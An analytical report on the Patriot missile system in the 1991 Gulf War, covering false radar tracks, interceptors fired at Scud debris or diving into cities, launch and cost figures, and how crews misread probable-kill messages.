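Some units recorded local time and others universal time, which was three hours behind. A later reader mistook the time of a headquarters message summarizing the night's events for the time of an attack. The entry for 18 February lists the false missiles again, a month later. Each clerk had copied or misread a report from someone who believed that a Scud had come, and as the entries multiplied, they looked like agreement between witnesses.

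### Alarms that did not come from Patriot

The Department's count of false targets excludes the 60 or more false alarms in the Gulf theatre, most of which came from satellites. At least two came from another kind of sensor, which had picked up a radar that Scud units used to measure the wind by tracking weather balloons. Before the war, between 25 and 30 December 1990, the U.S. Space Command issued five false alarms, though three of these were responses to real missiles that Iraq was test-firing.

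On 17 January, the night before the first Patriot launch, an alarm sent the 250 members of an Army hospital unit downstairs in masks and chemical suits. They sheltered in empty apartments for two hours until the all-clear. According to the unit's account, they learned after the war that a radar had supposedly confused returning American B-52 bombers with Scuds. The Department does not endorse this explanation.

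False alarms were mistakes by the people who read the satellite data, and they could cancel an alarm, often doing so within minutes. False alarms became less frequent after the first eight days of the war, possibly because these people became better at judging the data or changed their procedures. A battery in automatic mode, however, could fire at a false target without anyone making a judgement, and its crew then had only seconds to destroy the interceptor in flight.

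The two kinds of error could still reinforce each other. Soldiers who heard a Patriot explode after an alarm had good reason to connect the explosion with the alarm. On 17 January some units in the Dhahran area reported impacts and fragments although no battery had fired, so it is not surprising that witnesses reported a Scud the next morning, after a battery had fired.

### A launch in Turkey

On 22 January a Patriot took off from Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey from which American planes were bombing Iraq. It exploded in the air and did no harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Scud Missile Fired by Mistake* (1991), a Turkish military spokesman said that the missile had launched by accident during a routine check. An American spokesman confirmed only that a Patriot had destroyed itself after launch and that an investigation had begun.

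Journalists near the base saw a returning American warplane drop two burning objects, which fell towards the city of Adana trailing black smoke. The official version left this out. One reporter said that the Patriot was launched immediately afterwards. The timing may have been a coincidence, since objects dropped from a plane on its way in to land would have fallen far more slowly than a Scud. It is also possible that the computer mistook the objects for a missile, or that signals from the plane created a false target, as they did in Saudi Arabia. Two local merchants reported a second Patriot, which both spokesmen denied. The launch was certainly a mistake, but it is unknown whether it had the same cause as the launches at Dhahran. The Department's count of 20 false detections covers only the Gulf theatre.

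### Covering the radars and changing the software

Soldiers fitted makeshift shrouds over the open backs of the radars to keep stray signals out, and the Army introduced new software meant to stop the computer from making tracks out of any that still got in. The Department says that these measures "eventually resolved the problem", but does not give a date for either. The software kept changing during the war. According to the Army history's appendix, all the wartime versions were variants of a release that had not yet reached any unit when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

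The best evidence that the repairs worked is that the Department found no Patriot firing at a false target after 23 January, although the air war continued for five more weeks and the jamming pods and radar planes stayed in use. The Department says only that the repairs are "presumably" the reason. Around the same time, units were also beginning to require an operator's order for each launch, which would have prevented some launches even if false tracks had kept appearing. The Department also worked from reports that mostly described engagements, so its count could easily have missed false tracks that crews ignored.

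If the repairs did end the launches, engineers found and fixed the fault in less than a week, while newspapers were still praising the interception at Dhahran. The Army's own analysts certainly knew of the false targets by July 1991, 14 months before the public admission. A contractor's secret assessment for the U.S. Army Missile Command that month included the number of interceptors that batteries had fired at them.

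False tracks appeared again in the next war against Iraq. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a Military.com article, relays Texas television reporter Robert Riggs's finding that "ghost" missiles had appeared on Patriot radars hundreds of times before and during the 2003 invasion. Soldiers had only unreliable mobile phones for checking with other batteries whether a target was real. The cause may have differed from that in 1991, because covering the back of a radar does not block stray signals that reach it from the front.

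## Why did Patriots go after debris and dive into the ground?

Soldiers could keep stray signals out of a radar by covering its back, but the radar still detected pieces of broken Scuds because they were solid objects in front of it. Batteries fired about 47 interceptors at this debris. Some other interceptors flew into the ground and exploded, in several cases in the cities the batteries were defending.

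### How one Scud became several tracks

Video of the engagement over Riyadh on 26 January clearly shows a Scud breaking up. In Lewis and Postol's frame-by-frame analysis, the Scud first trails a glowing wake, probably of hot debris already coming off the body. Then it brightens, a luminous cloud forms within a few tenths of a second, and two objects emerge from the front. One of them, the warhead section, pulls away and hits the ground about 11 seconds later. Most Scuds broke up like this at an altitude of 10 kilometres or more. Lewis and Postol suspect that many broke up in several stages, and that the one seen here was only the largest.

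The air then separated the pieces by weight and size. In multiples of gravity:

deceleration = air pressure on the object ÷ ballistic coefficient

The ballistic coefficient is an object's weight divided by its frontal area, adjusted for its shape. Lewis and Postol assume a coefficient of about 15 tonnes per square metre for an intact Scud and 5 for the warhead section after the missile breaks up. At an altitude of 11.4 kilometres and a speed of 2 kilometres per second, the pressure of the oncoming air is about 73 tonnes per square metre. The intact missile therefore decelerates at about 5 times the acceleration of gravity, and the warhead section at about 15 times.

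A length of empty fuel tank is much lighter for its size than the warhead section. If its ballistic coefficient were a third of the warhead section's, it would slow at 45 times gravity. The warhead's altitude and speed in the table come from Lewis and Postol's model. The last two columns are a rough calculation for this imaginary piece of tank.

| Time after break-up | Warhead's altitude | Warhead's speed | Tank's speed | Distance between them |
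|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 11.4 km | 2.04 km/s | 2.04 km/s | 0 m |
| 1 s | 10.0 km | 1.90 km/s | 1.66 km/s | 130 m |
| 2 s | 8.8 km | 1.75 km/s | 1.36 km/s | 460 m |
| 3 s | 7.6 km | 1.61 km/s | 1.14 km/s | 890 m |

For the first second, the warhead and the tank are so close that both would fit inside the 275-metre region the computer searched for its target, and the computer could have continued the old track on either one. After three seconds, the tank is nearly 900 metres behind and moving about 30 per cent more slowly, so the warhead is easy to pick out. But by then the warhead has lost a third of its altitude and is ten seconds from the ground.

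Thin sheets of metal would have fallen behind the warhead almost at once, but heavy pieces were more of a problem. According to the Department of Defense, the engine section sometimes broke off as well as the warhead, and the body between them was then light enough to land almost intact. A dense engine section could have kept up with the warhead for longer than any piece of tank.

A Scud that broke up at a greater altitude gave the battery more time, but its pieces also separated more slowly. At 20 kilometres the air is about a quarter as dense as at 11, so the pieces would have needed about twice as long to move the same distance apart.

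The Scud was hard to hit even before it broke up. The one filmed on 26 January seems to have followed a corkscrew path with about one turn per second. A corkscrew with a radius of only 10 metres would mean a sideways acceleration of about 40 times gravity, and could carry the warhead out of an interceptor's lethal range. Colonel David Heebner, who commanded the American Patriot units in Israel, told Congress that the Army had trained against a fast ball and that the Iraqis "threw a knuckle ball", a baseball pitch that wobbles unpredictably.

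### What the computer did with the pieces

Because the radar could follow several ballistic missiles at once, a group of fast objects could look like an attack by several Scuds. Just after a Scud broke up, a piece of its tank still had the missile's speed, direction and altitude, so its predicted landing point was probably inside the defended zone. The piece could therefore pass all the computer's pre-launch checks, and the computer could assign interceptors to it. The computer might have rejected the piece once it had slowed down, but it is unclear how slow an object had to be before the software stopped treating it as a Scud.

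Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told Congress in April 1992 that a team of Israeli experts had found that the Patriot system could not distinguish a warhead from debris. He said the team had studied the interceptions during the war, with representatives of Raytheon and the U.S. Army taking part. His testimony appears in *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the House Committee on Governmental Operations' summary of its inquiry. The committee also concluded that the break-up of the Scuds made targeting difficult.

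For the first interceptors fired at a Scud, the problem arose mostly after launch. The defence analyst Norman Friedman, in a 1991 book that the Department of Defense quotes, estimates that 15 to 18 seconds passed between engagement and the destruction of the missile. On 26 January the first interceptor flew for about 17 seconds before it exploded, and the Scud broke up about a second later. The Scud was therefore more than 30 kilometres up and still largely in one piece when the battery fired. Comparing speeds would not have helped then, because there was only one large object to measure. If the Scud broke up while an interceptor was in flight, the computer had to keep steering the interceptor towards the right piece.

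A battery that waited for the pieces to separate before firing would have had to intercept the warhead very low. On 25 January, an interceptor left its launcher at about the point in a Scud's fall where Scuds typically broke up, and it exploded only about 2.5 kilometres above Riyadh. Waiting another two or three seconds would have made the interception even lower.

Any interceptor launched after a Scud broke up could go straight to a piece of debris. Lewis and Postol think the problem went uncorrected until after the attacks of 25 January, by which time more than half of the war's engagements had taken place. From 26 January, operators in Israel could choose the fastest-falling object. The problem lasted longer in Riyadh. According to the Department of Defense, batteries there fired four interceptors at one Scud on 28 January, and three engaged debris.

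A video from Riyadh on 22 January may show the same thing. Four Patriots and probably two Scuds are visible, but the Patriots do not seem to be engaging the Scuds. Lewis and Postol find the scene difficult to interpret. The Patriots may have been heading for debris, or they may have been engaging a third Scud outside the picture, since Iraq fired three at the city that morning.

### Did Patriots chase other Patriots?

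In the first attack on Riyadh, early on 21 January, batteries launched 26 interceptors at four Scuds. Two more Scuds approached Dhahran at about the same time. The Army's headquarters explained the total of 14 kills for both cities by saying that Patriots "went after" other Patriots.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The Department of Defense study cites only one short report, written by people at a headquarters rather than at a battery's screens. No continuous radar recordings exist to confirm the explanation.

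The claim is also hard to reconcile with how the system worked. An interceptor climbs towards its target, whereas a Scud falls, and the battery that launched the interceptor must track it to steer it. A neighbouring battery might have mistaken an interceptor that had turned downwards for a Scud, but it seems more plausible that a battery tracked the remains of one that had blown itself up. An Army corps's air defence log for 21 January suggests that some Patriots had fired at fragments left by earlier interceptions. Those fragments could have included pieces of Patriots, and the headquarters may have passed on a garbled account of this.

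False kill reports could explain the figure of 14 even if no Patriots chased each other. The system reported a probable kill when an interceptor exploded near the point where the computer expected the target, even if the target was a piece of fuel tank. With 26 interceptors in the air over Riyadh alone, crews could easily have received 14 such messages from six Scuds. The House Committee on Governmental Operations quotes testimony from GAO investigators, who found several other attacks in which operators had reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles.

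### Three launches at Tel Aviv

At about 6 p.m. on 25 January, a battery at Dov Airport, just north of central Tel Aviv, launched three interceptors as a television camera filmed. The first flew in a low arc and hit the ground about nine seconds after launch. The flash lit up its exhaust trail, so its whole path is visible on the video.

A Patriot normally reaches 1.5 kilometres per second in 12 seconds. If it accelerates steadily, it covers about 5 kilometres in the first nine:

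distance = ½ × (1,500 ÷ 12) × 9² ≈ 5,000 metres

The interceptor therefore probably came down in or near the city. It still carried its 40 kilograms of explosive and enough fuel for another three seconds of flight.

Two more explosions followed, the first of them one second after the impact. Lewis and Postol think the Patriot's impact may have set them off. Or one may have been the Scud that the Patriot was launched against, and the other a Scud landing further away.

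The third interceptor exploded in the air a few seconds after launch. A video from Riyadh on 24 February shows a similar early explosion. For that engagement, the Department of Defense lists a malfunction and a "command destruct", an order from the battery for the interceptor to destroy itself. The same may have happened at Tel Aviv, but the video cannot show whether the battery ordered the explosion or the interceptor failed by itself.

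According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Die as Scuds Hit Tel Aviv, Saudi Arabia* (1991), Iraq fired seven Scuds at Israel that evening, and Patriots destroyed six in mid-air. The seventh hit a house in Tel Aviv and killed a neighbour, and 66 people were injured. The paper reported that debris from the destroyed Scuds fell on greater Tel Aviv and near Haifa. But videos from that day show at least two Scuds exploding on the ground in Tel Aviv, along with two Patriots there and one in Haifa. Patriots that hit the ground may therefore have caused some of the damage to windows and shutters.

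### Two ways into the ground

In all, Lewis and Postol identify at least five Patriots hitting the ground on the videos. They treat several further scenes as probable repeats of these five from other cameras. Their descriptions of the paths distinguish two patterns:

| Date | Place | Path before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or 21 January | Dhahran | Climbed, then turned sharply down |
| 21 January | Riyadh | Climbed, then turned sharply down |
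| 25 January | Tel Aviv | Low arc |
| 25 January | Tel Aviv | Climbed, then turned sharply down |
| 25 January | Haifa | Low arc, perhaps slightly higher |

An interceptor could have flown a low arc because it correctly followed a bad plan. As Sullivan and colleagues explain, an interceptor flies out to a point on the Scud's expected path, then turns and flies up that path in reverse. The lower the computer plans the interception, the closer to the ground the interceptor has to fly. Lewis and Postol think the computer gave the first Tel Aviv interceptor a path so low that it ran into the ground. Debris may have contributed, because if the computer picked up a piece of a Scud late, when the piece was already low, it could have planned an equally low interception.

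These interceptors were already climbing, so their sharp turns must have another explanation. Lewis and Postol say only that the turns may reflect some other problem with the system. Two engagements in which no Patriot hit the ground may help explain them.

On the night of 25 January, a Scud passed over the Marriott hotel in Riyadh, and a Patriot followed it down on roughly the same path. The Patriot's motor seems to have burned out only as the missile passed the hotel, so it had turned downwards within about 12 seconds of launch. The Patriot exploded in the air 1.1 seconds after the Scud hit the ground. Barnaby Mason, a BBC reporter, described the Patriot as racing after the Scud.

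An exhaust trail at Tel Aviv on 11 February shows another Patriot trying to turn and chase a warhead. Lewis and Postol infer that the system had first sent the missile to the wrong point.

The computer could therefore turn an interceptor back to chase a target that had passed it. If the target was already near the ground, or if the track had jumped to a lower object, this turn could have sent the interceptor into the ground. No recording of the computer's commands is available to test this explanation for the three sharp dives.

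### How many hit the ground?

The videos cover only about half of the engagements, so more than five Patriots probably hit the ground. Lewis and Postol asked three Israelis, who gave figures of 8, 9 and 11 for Israel alone. They do not name the three or say how they knew. The lowest figure is still plausible, because the videos show three such impacts in Israel and a camera pointed at the sky could easily miss an interceptor flying just above the rooftops.

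John Conyers, the chairman of the House committee, asked the Army in writing whether reports of eight Patriots hitting the ground in Israel were correct. The Army's answer is classified. Hildreth (1992), a congressional analyst, notes in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* that the Army counted destroyed warheads in its own assessment and did not examine the system's overall performance. He writes that this left questions open, including why Patriots "plunged into the ground" soon after launch. The assessment also left out damage and casualties caused by falling debris from Scuds and Patriots.

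Some of the impacts may have hurt people. Lewis and Postol attribute one case of casualties and damage in Riyadh to a Patriot. It probably happened during the attack of 21 January, when an explosion near an office building blew out a wall and left a crater about three metres across. Twelve people had minor injuries.

Many years later, Postol told the news site Motherboard that Raytheon had at first blamed the Israeli crews, saying that the dives had happened only in Israel because the Israelis did not know what they were doing. He said that he and Lewis then found videos of the same thing in Saudi Arabia. Raytheon did not respond to Motherboard's request for comment, so this account comes only from Postol, who was one of the company's main critics. But both filmed impacts in Saudi Arabia came before the first Patriot engagement in Israel, on 22 January, which counts against the explanation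 he attributes to Raytheon.

### Raising the minimum altitude

After 25 January, the Army changed the software to raise the minimum altitude at which Patriot would try to intercept a Scud. The computer could then no longer plan an intercept so low that the interceptor had to fly just above the rooftops. The change may also have prevented some sharp turns, if the interceptors that made them had been chasing something low. Lewis and Postol do not give the old or the new altitude.

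They know of no reports of Patriots diving into the ground after that date, which is fairly good evidence that the change worked. If the Israeli figures are right, a drop from at least eight impacts in Israel in four days to none in the last month of the war would be surprising if it were due to chance. But engagements also became less frequent, and operators in Israel began ordering launches themselves at about the same time, so the new limit may not be the only reason for the drop.

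Some interceptors still exploded at low altitude. On 12 February one exploded over the Tel Aviv area less than six seconds before the Scud's warhead hit the ground. Lewis and Postol estimate that the interceptor was at 3.5 kilometres. The new minimum altitude may have been lower than that, or the interceptor may have missed higher up and destroyed itself later. The second explanation would fit its distance from the Scud, which was at least 350 metres.

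The higher minimum altitude for interception made it harder to tell the warhead from the debris by speed, because the air had less time to slow the debris. On the figures in the table above, a minimum of 7.6 kilometres would leave three seconds between the break-up and the last permitted interception, and a minimum of 10 kilometres would leave one second.

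## How many missiles were fired, at what, and why several for each Scud?

Batteries fired about twice as many interceptors at debris as at false targets. Together these took up nearly half of the 158 launches:

| Target | Interceptors | Share of all launches |
|---|---|---|
| False targets | about 24 | 15% |
| Debris | about 47 | 30% |
| Scuds | about 87 | 55% |

### Where the figures come from

The total of 158 comes from official statements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* (1992) credits all 158 launches to American forces. This is probably loose wording, because General Colin Powell, then the most senior American officer, told reporters on 23 January that an Israeli crew had fired at the Scud that hit the Tel Aviv area the day before. The magazine includes the launch in Turkey in the total and says the interceptor was mistakenly fired at an allied aircraft and missed.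 What journalists saw near the base fits this account better than the Turkish spokesman's account of an accident during a routine check.

The breakdown by target is based on Joseph Lovece's article in *Defense Week*, which also revealed the problem with stray signals. Lewis and Postol took the figures of 24 and 47 from it and subtracted them from 158 to get 87 launches at Scuds. Any error in those two figures therefore carries over into the 87. The Department of Defense also cites a report that gives 22 launches at false targets instead of 24, which would leave 89 at Scuds.

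According to the House Committee on Governmental Operations, at least 45 per cent of the interceptors were fired at debris or false targets. The committee does not give a separate figure for each, but Lovece's figures add up to 71 of 158 interceptors, or 44.9 per cent. If 22 interceptors were fired at false targets instead of 24, the share would be 43.7 per cent. The committee and Lovece were probably using the same Army figures, so neither independently confirms the other.

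False radar tracks may not have caused all 24 launches. Lewis and Postol describe the interceptors as launched "accidentally", which could also cover a launcher fault. On 19 January, U.S. Central Command told reporters that two Patriots had been fired unintentionally in Saudi Arabia. These were almost certainly the two launches in Riyadh that the Saudi Press Agency blamed on a technical error. Official statements collected by Hildreth show that investigators were still looking for the cause five days later.

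The debris figure is harder to trust, because the Army had few records of what each interceptor was following. Digital recorders ran in only three of the roughly 47 engagements, according to Lewis and Postol. Hildreth adds that a battery printed its tracking data only if an officer pressed a button during the attack. It is also unclear how to classify an interceptor that was fired at an intact Scud but ended up following a piece of fuel tank.

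### How many for each Scud?

The Army first counted 47 engagements, and it is only a coincidence that this equals the number of interceptors fired at debris. The average number of interceptors per engagement depends on which launches are included:

- all launches: 158 ÷ 47 = 3.4
- launches at Scuds and debris: 134 ÷ 47 = 2.9
- launches at Scuds only: 87 ÷ 47 = 1.9

The figure of 3.4 is misleading because it includes interceptors that batteries fired when there was no Scud. When a Scud did arrive, batteries fired an average of 2.9 interceptors, 1.9 of them at the Scud itself. With the later count of 44 engagements, the averages rise slightly, to 3.6, 3.0 and 2.0.

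News videos offer a partial check. Lewis and Postol could judge 33 intercept attempts in 18 engagements, and their list shows how many there were against each Scud:

| Attempts against one Scud | Engagements | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **All** | **18** | **33** |

The average is 1.8, close to the 1.9 from Lovece's figures. But the cameras missed some interceptors, and in three of the seven engagements with a single attempt, the videos show four other Patriots that blew up too early, exploded behind clouds or exploded when the Scud was out of sight. Including these four raises the average to 2.1. On the other hand, Lewis and Postol think some of the 33 may have exploded near debris trailing behind the Scud, and Lovece's figures might count those as launches at debris. The videos therefore support an average of about two.

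### Why fire two?

As standard practice, Patriot batteries fired two interceptors at each Scud, about three seconds apart. Major General Richard Beltson, an Army procurement official, told a House committee in March 1991 that batteries launched two as soon as they had an incoming missile, to reach the kill probability the Army wanted.

Batteries seem to have treated false targets the same way. The battery at Dhahran fired two interceptors on 18 January, and two were fired by mistake in Riyadh the next day. At two per target, 24 interceptors would be enough for 12 of the 20 false detections, which is plausible because the Department of Defense says batteries did not fire at every one.

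The case for firing more than one comes from a simple formula. If each interceptor has a probability *p* of destroying the target, and the result of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that at least one of *n* interceptors succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p) is the chance that one interceptor fails. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* interceptors fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one works.

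| Chance for each interceptor | One fired | Two fired | Three fired | Four fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 66% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 99% | over 99% |

Each extra interceptor adds less to the chance of stopping a Scud than the one before. If each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the second adds 25 percentage points, the third about 13 and the fourth about 6. Firing two is a sensible compromise if missiles are expensive and each has a fairly good chance of success.

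Batteries did not have time to save missiles by firing one at a Scud, waiting to see whether it worked, and firing again only after a miss. In the engagement over Riyadh on 26 January, the first interceptor exploded about 17 seconds after launch, when the warhead was about 12 seconds from the ground. If the battery had waited for that result, its next interceptor would have met the warhead below about 2.5 kilometres, the already low altitude at which an interceptor filmed in Riyadh the night before reached its Scud.

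The gap of three seconds between launches shrank to much less by the time the interceptors reached the Scud. At 1.5 kilometres per second, the second interceptor was 4.5 kilometres behind the first. It and the Scud were approaching each other at about 3.5 kilometres per second:

4.5 km ÷ 3.5 km/s ≈ 1.3 seconds

Lewis and Postol measured the same interval, 1.3 seconds, between the two explosions on the video from 26 January. In that time, the Scud fell from about 11.5 to 9.5 kilometres and broke up. The first interceptor had a large missile to hit, while the second had to find a warhead just emerging from a cloud of debris.

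### When every interceptor makes the same mistake

The formula works only if the interceptors fail independently, but two interceptors from one battery relied on the same radar, computer and track. If the track was on a piece of fuel tank, or the computer had predicted the wrong meeting point, both would fly to the wrong place.

A second term can represent such errors. If *s* is the probability of a shared error that makes every interceptor miss, the chance of success becomes:

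(1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose, for illustration, that the computer chooses the wrong aim point half the time, and that each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the warhead when the aim point is right. One interceptor then has a 40 per cent chance overall. The table compares this battery with one whose interceptors also have a 40 per cent chance each but fail independently.

| Interceptors fired | Independent failures | Shared aim point |
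|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 87% | 49.9% |

With a shared aim point, the second interceptor adds only 8 percentage points, and even a hundred interceptors could not raise the chance above 50 per cent. Someone who looked only at single-shot results could not tell these two batteries apart and would expect far too much from firing four interceptors.

The fuze could also make several interceptors fail for the same reason. According to the House committee, the Army said the fuze could set off an interceptor at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a warhead. Theodore Postol explained to the committee that the pellets spread out as they fly, so the chance of a hit falls with the square of the distance. At six times the distance, the chance is about one thirty-sixth as high. Four interceptors exploding that far away would together put about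 a ninth as many pellets on the warhead as one interceptor exploding at the right distance.

Firing from another battery would have avoided some of these errors, because that battery had its own radar and computer and might have had a correct track when its neighbour's was wrong. But its interceptors had the same fuze, and its computer might have been running the same flawed software.

### Three engagements on film

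On 26 January, two interceptors were fired at a single Scud over Riyadh. Lewis and Postol classify the first as a clear miss. If it exploded in the Scud's wake, as the video suggests, it was about 630 metres from the Scud and had probably destroyed itself after finding no target. The flash of the second covered the warhead in the video, but the warhead emerged apparently unharmed and exploded on open ground 11 seconds later.

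A flash that covers the target on video is poor evidence of a hit. Lewis and Postol estimate that the flashes on these night-time videos were around 100 metres across, whereas the pellets were lethal only within five to ten metres. The second interceptor could therefore have missed by several times the lethal distance with no visible gap. Since one interceptor missed by hundreds of metres and the other came fairly close, a single wrong aim point probably does not explain both failures. The Scud's corkscrew path may have made it harder for both interceptors to hit, but a corkscrew a few metres wide could not explain a miss of 630 metres.

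The night before, a battery in Riyadh had fired only one interceptor at the first of two Scuds. The interceptor probably hit. The Scud came out of the flash much brighter and flared a fifth of a second later, probably because its body was breaking apart, but its warhead still exploded on the ground. Lewis and Postol think the interceptor may have exploded slightly too late, so its pellets tore into the body behind the warhead. More interceptors with the same delay could also have hit the Scud without stopping its warhead.

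It is unclear why the battery fired only one interceptor at the first Scud. The interception was very low, and an interceptor launched three seconds later would have met the warhead even lower, so the computer may have calculated that there was no time for another. The second Scud arrived about ten seconds after the first, and at least two interceptors were launched at it. One missed by a large distance, and another exploded after the warhead had demolished a government building.

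On 11 February, one battery fired four interceptors at a Scud over Tel Aviv, and all four were clear misses. Their number alone is weak evidence of a shared error. Of the 33 attempts on the videos, 25 were clear misses, or about 76 per cent. If each attempt had missed independently at that rate, four misses in a row would still happen about a third of the time:

(25 ÷ 33)⁴ ≈ 0.33

The fourth interceptor's exhaust trail is better evidence, because it suggests that the system sent that interceptor to the wrong point. If the system gave the other three a similar aim point, firing more interceptors could not have helped.

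Lewis and Postol do not know why the battery fired four interceptors. The fourth exploded while its motor was still burning or just after it burned out, so it had flown for no more than about 12 seconds, compared with 17 for the first interceptor on 26 January, which suggests it was launched late. The computer may have recorded the earlier interceptors as misses and fired again, or the Scud may have broken into two pieces and the battery may have fired two interceptors at each.

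### Several tracks and several batteries

The rule was to fire two interceptors at each track, so the number of launches grew with every extra track and every extra battery:

launches = batteries firing × tracks each one engages × interceptors per track

One battery with a single track would fire two interceptors. If the Scud had broken into two large pieces, the same battery would fire four, and two batteries engaging both pieces would fire eight.

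Beltson described batteries firing four Patriots at one Scud that was in two pieces, and said that missiles would go after the debris. The defence analyst Norman Friedman, quoted by the Department of Defense, said that batteries had to fire four interceptors at a broken-up Scud to make sure that at least two attacked the warhead section. The two accounts are compatible. If nobody could tell which of the two pieces was the warhead, batteries had to fire two missiles at each to be sure of firing two at the warhead, which meant that the other two went at debris.

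Batteries used more interceptors when Scuds broke into pieces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, five Scuds in the first attack on Saudi Arabia broke into 14 objects, and batteries fired 28 interceptors, two at each object. Only five of the objects were warheads, so batteries would have fired 18 of the interceptors at debris.

The magazine's account differs slightly from the Department of Defense's, which gives 26 interceptors and four Scuds for the first attack on Riyadh. The magazine also repeats the story of a successful interception at Dhahran before Iraq had fired anything at Saudi Arabia, so its details may be unreliable. But in both accounts, Patriot batteries fired 18 more interceptors than the two needed for each Scud. If most of those were fired at debris, that one night accounts for more than a third of all the launches at debris in the war.

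Officials stopped giving these numbers almost at once. On 20 January, the Pentagon announced that batteries near Dhahran had fired five interceptors at two Scuds, and that one of the five might have hit debris. The next day, a spokesman said the Pentagon had decided to "fuzz it up a little bit" and would no longer give a figure. On 31 January, a reporter asked about a claim that each Scud was taking five to seven Patriots. Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly replied that this was not his report and that the "engagement ratios" were satisfactory. The claim was about right for the first attack on Riyadh, when batteries used 26 interceptors for four Scuds, or 6.5 each, but it was much too high for the war as a whole.

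Overlapping coverage could also help explain the 28 interceptors. If several batteries in automatic mode tracked the same falling object, and each predicted an impact in its own defended zone, they could all fire at it. The battalion was supposed to prevent this by assigning targets, but that required working radio links and enough time.

Batteries in Israel certainly overlapped. When asked why an Israeli crew and not an American one had fired at the Scud on 22 January, Powell said either could have done it, "whoever was in position". The Israelis fired because the American crew had a generator problem. If both crews had been ready and nobody had assigned the target, four interceptors might have gone up instead of two. It is unclear how often two batteries fired at the same Scud. Overlap cannot explain the four interceptors used at Tel Aviv on 11 February, because one battery fired them all.

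The practice later became less uniform. Beltson said that doctrine differed by location and that in some places, where crews knew the Scuds would not break up, batteries fired only one interceptor at each.

### What did the missiles cost, and were there enough?

Air & Space Forces Magazine prices each interceptor at $600,000. The Harvard Crimson's *Patriot No Help to Raytheon Sales*, an article on the company's orders after the war, calls them million-dollar missiles. The figures may include different costs, or the student newspaper may have rounded up.

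| Target | Interceptors | At $600,000 each | At $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| False targets | 24 | $14 million | $24 million |
| Debris | 47 | $28 million | $47 million |
| Scuds | 87 | $52 million | $87 million |
| **All** | **158** | **$95 million** | **$158 million** |

At the lower price, an average engagement used about $1.7 million worth of interceptors, including those fired at debris. That was little compared with the damage a Scud could do to a city, so cost alone gave crews no strong reason to hold back, though a shortage of missiles would have given them a better one.

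Hildreth, citing an Army briefing, reports that the United States had only three PAC-2 missiles when it began sending troops to Saudi Arabia in August 1990, enough for one standard pair and one spare. By January 1991 it had 480, enough to fill 15 batteries with 32 missiles each.

The growth in the stock gives a rough idea of the rate of production:

(480 − 3) ÷ 5 months ≈ 95 missiles a month

This is an average, and the factory was probably making more by the end of the period than at the beginning. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported on 22 January that the Pentagon had ordered Raytheon to speed up production only weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. According to another Los Angeles Times (1991) article from the same day, the Pentagon was accelerating existing orders and had not placed new ones.

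The batteries fired the 158 interceptors, a third of the January stock, over about six weeks. Making that many would take a little more than seven weeks at the average production rate. Even if the factory had delivered nothing after the war began, 322 would have been left.

Supply therefore probably never limited how many interceptors batteries fired during the war. Kelly said on 31 January that there were "adequate" missiles, but a general would be unlikely to announce a shortage during a war. The Army's plans afterwards are stronger evidence. A spokesman for its missile command told The Harvard Crimson that the Army would buy only enough Patriots to replace those it had used. Beltson's explanation for the later single launches also didn't involve saving missiles.

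The Scuds that batteries did not engage do not suggest a shortage of missiles either. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 53 Scuds that came within Patriot coverage, six more than the Army's 47 engagements. Hildreth attributes a few failures to engage to system faults and does not mention empty launchers.

A battery could still have run short while hundreds of missiles were in storage elsewhere. The 26 interceptors launched in the first attack on Riyadh would have nearly emptied a full battery if it had fired them all. The magazine also reports that the United States flew four batteries to Israel with 32 Patriots. If that is correct, each battery had only eight missiles at first, enough for four pairs. But four batteries together have 32 launchers, so the magazine may have confused missiles with launchers.

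Firing at debris did little harm when Scuds came a few at a time, but in a large barrage it could have left batteries with no interceptors ready for the last warheads. The magazine reports that commandos found preparations in western Iraq for a final barrage of up to 29 missiles against Israel. The six batteries there had 192 interceptors ready to fire when their launchers were full. Against 29 Scuds, they would have needed 58 interceptors at two for each Scud, but 189 at the rate of the first attack on Riyadh.

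### Patriot use in 2026

Supply became a much greater problem in the 2026 war with Iran. *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026), an analysis by the American foreign policy institute FPRI, reports that coalition forces fired at least 1,700 Patriots in five weeks. That is about 340 a week, some 13 times the weekly average in 1991. FPRI does not say how many targets they fired at, so it is unclear whether they used more or fewer interceptors per target than the crews of 1991.

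Factories were making about 600 Patriots a year, so replacing the 1,700 would take nearly three years. At the average rate of late 1990, replacing the 158 would have taken less than two months. On 10 April, the Pentagon announced a $4.76 billion contract to speed up production. Many batteries now use the smaller PAC-3 as well as the older line used in 1991. According to TWZ's *U.S. Army Is Buying Older PAC-2 Patriot Missiles*, the Army has ordered new missiles descended from the PAC-2 for the first time in decades.

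## How did crews find out what was wrong, and what did they change?

After a Patriot crew fired, the battery's computer reported a probable kill if an interceptor had exploded near the point where the target should have been, or a miss if the interceptor had detected nothing and destroyed itself. The House Committee on Government Operations explains in *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* that the system could not determine whether an interceptor had hit its target.

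### What a probable kill meant

Three quite different outcomes produced the same message:

| What the interceptor did | Result the crew received | State of the warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Exploded within a few metres of the warhead | Probable kill | Probably destroyed |
| Exploded at six times the necessary distance | Probable kill | Almost certainly intact |
| Exploded beside a piece of fuel tank | Probable kill | Intact |
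| Detected nothing and destroyed itself | Miss | Intact |

The second row comes from the chief engineer of the Army's Patriot project office. In a GAO report that Lewis and Postol quote, he said the system would still record a kill at that distance.

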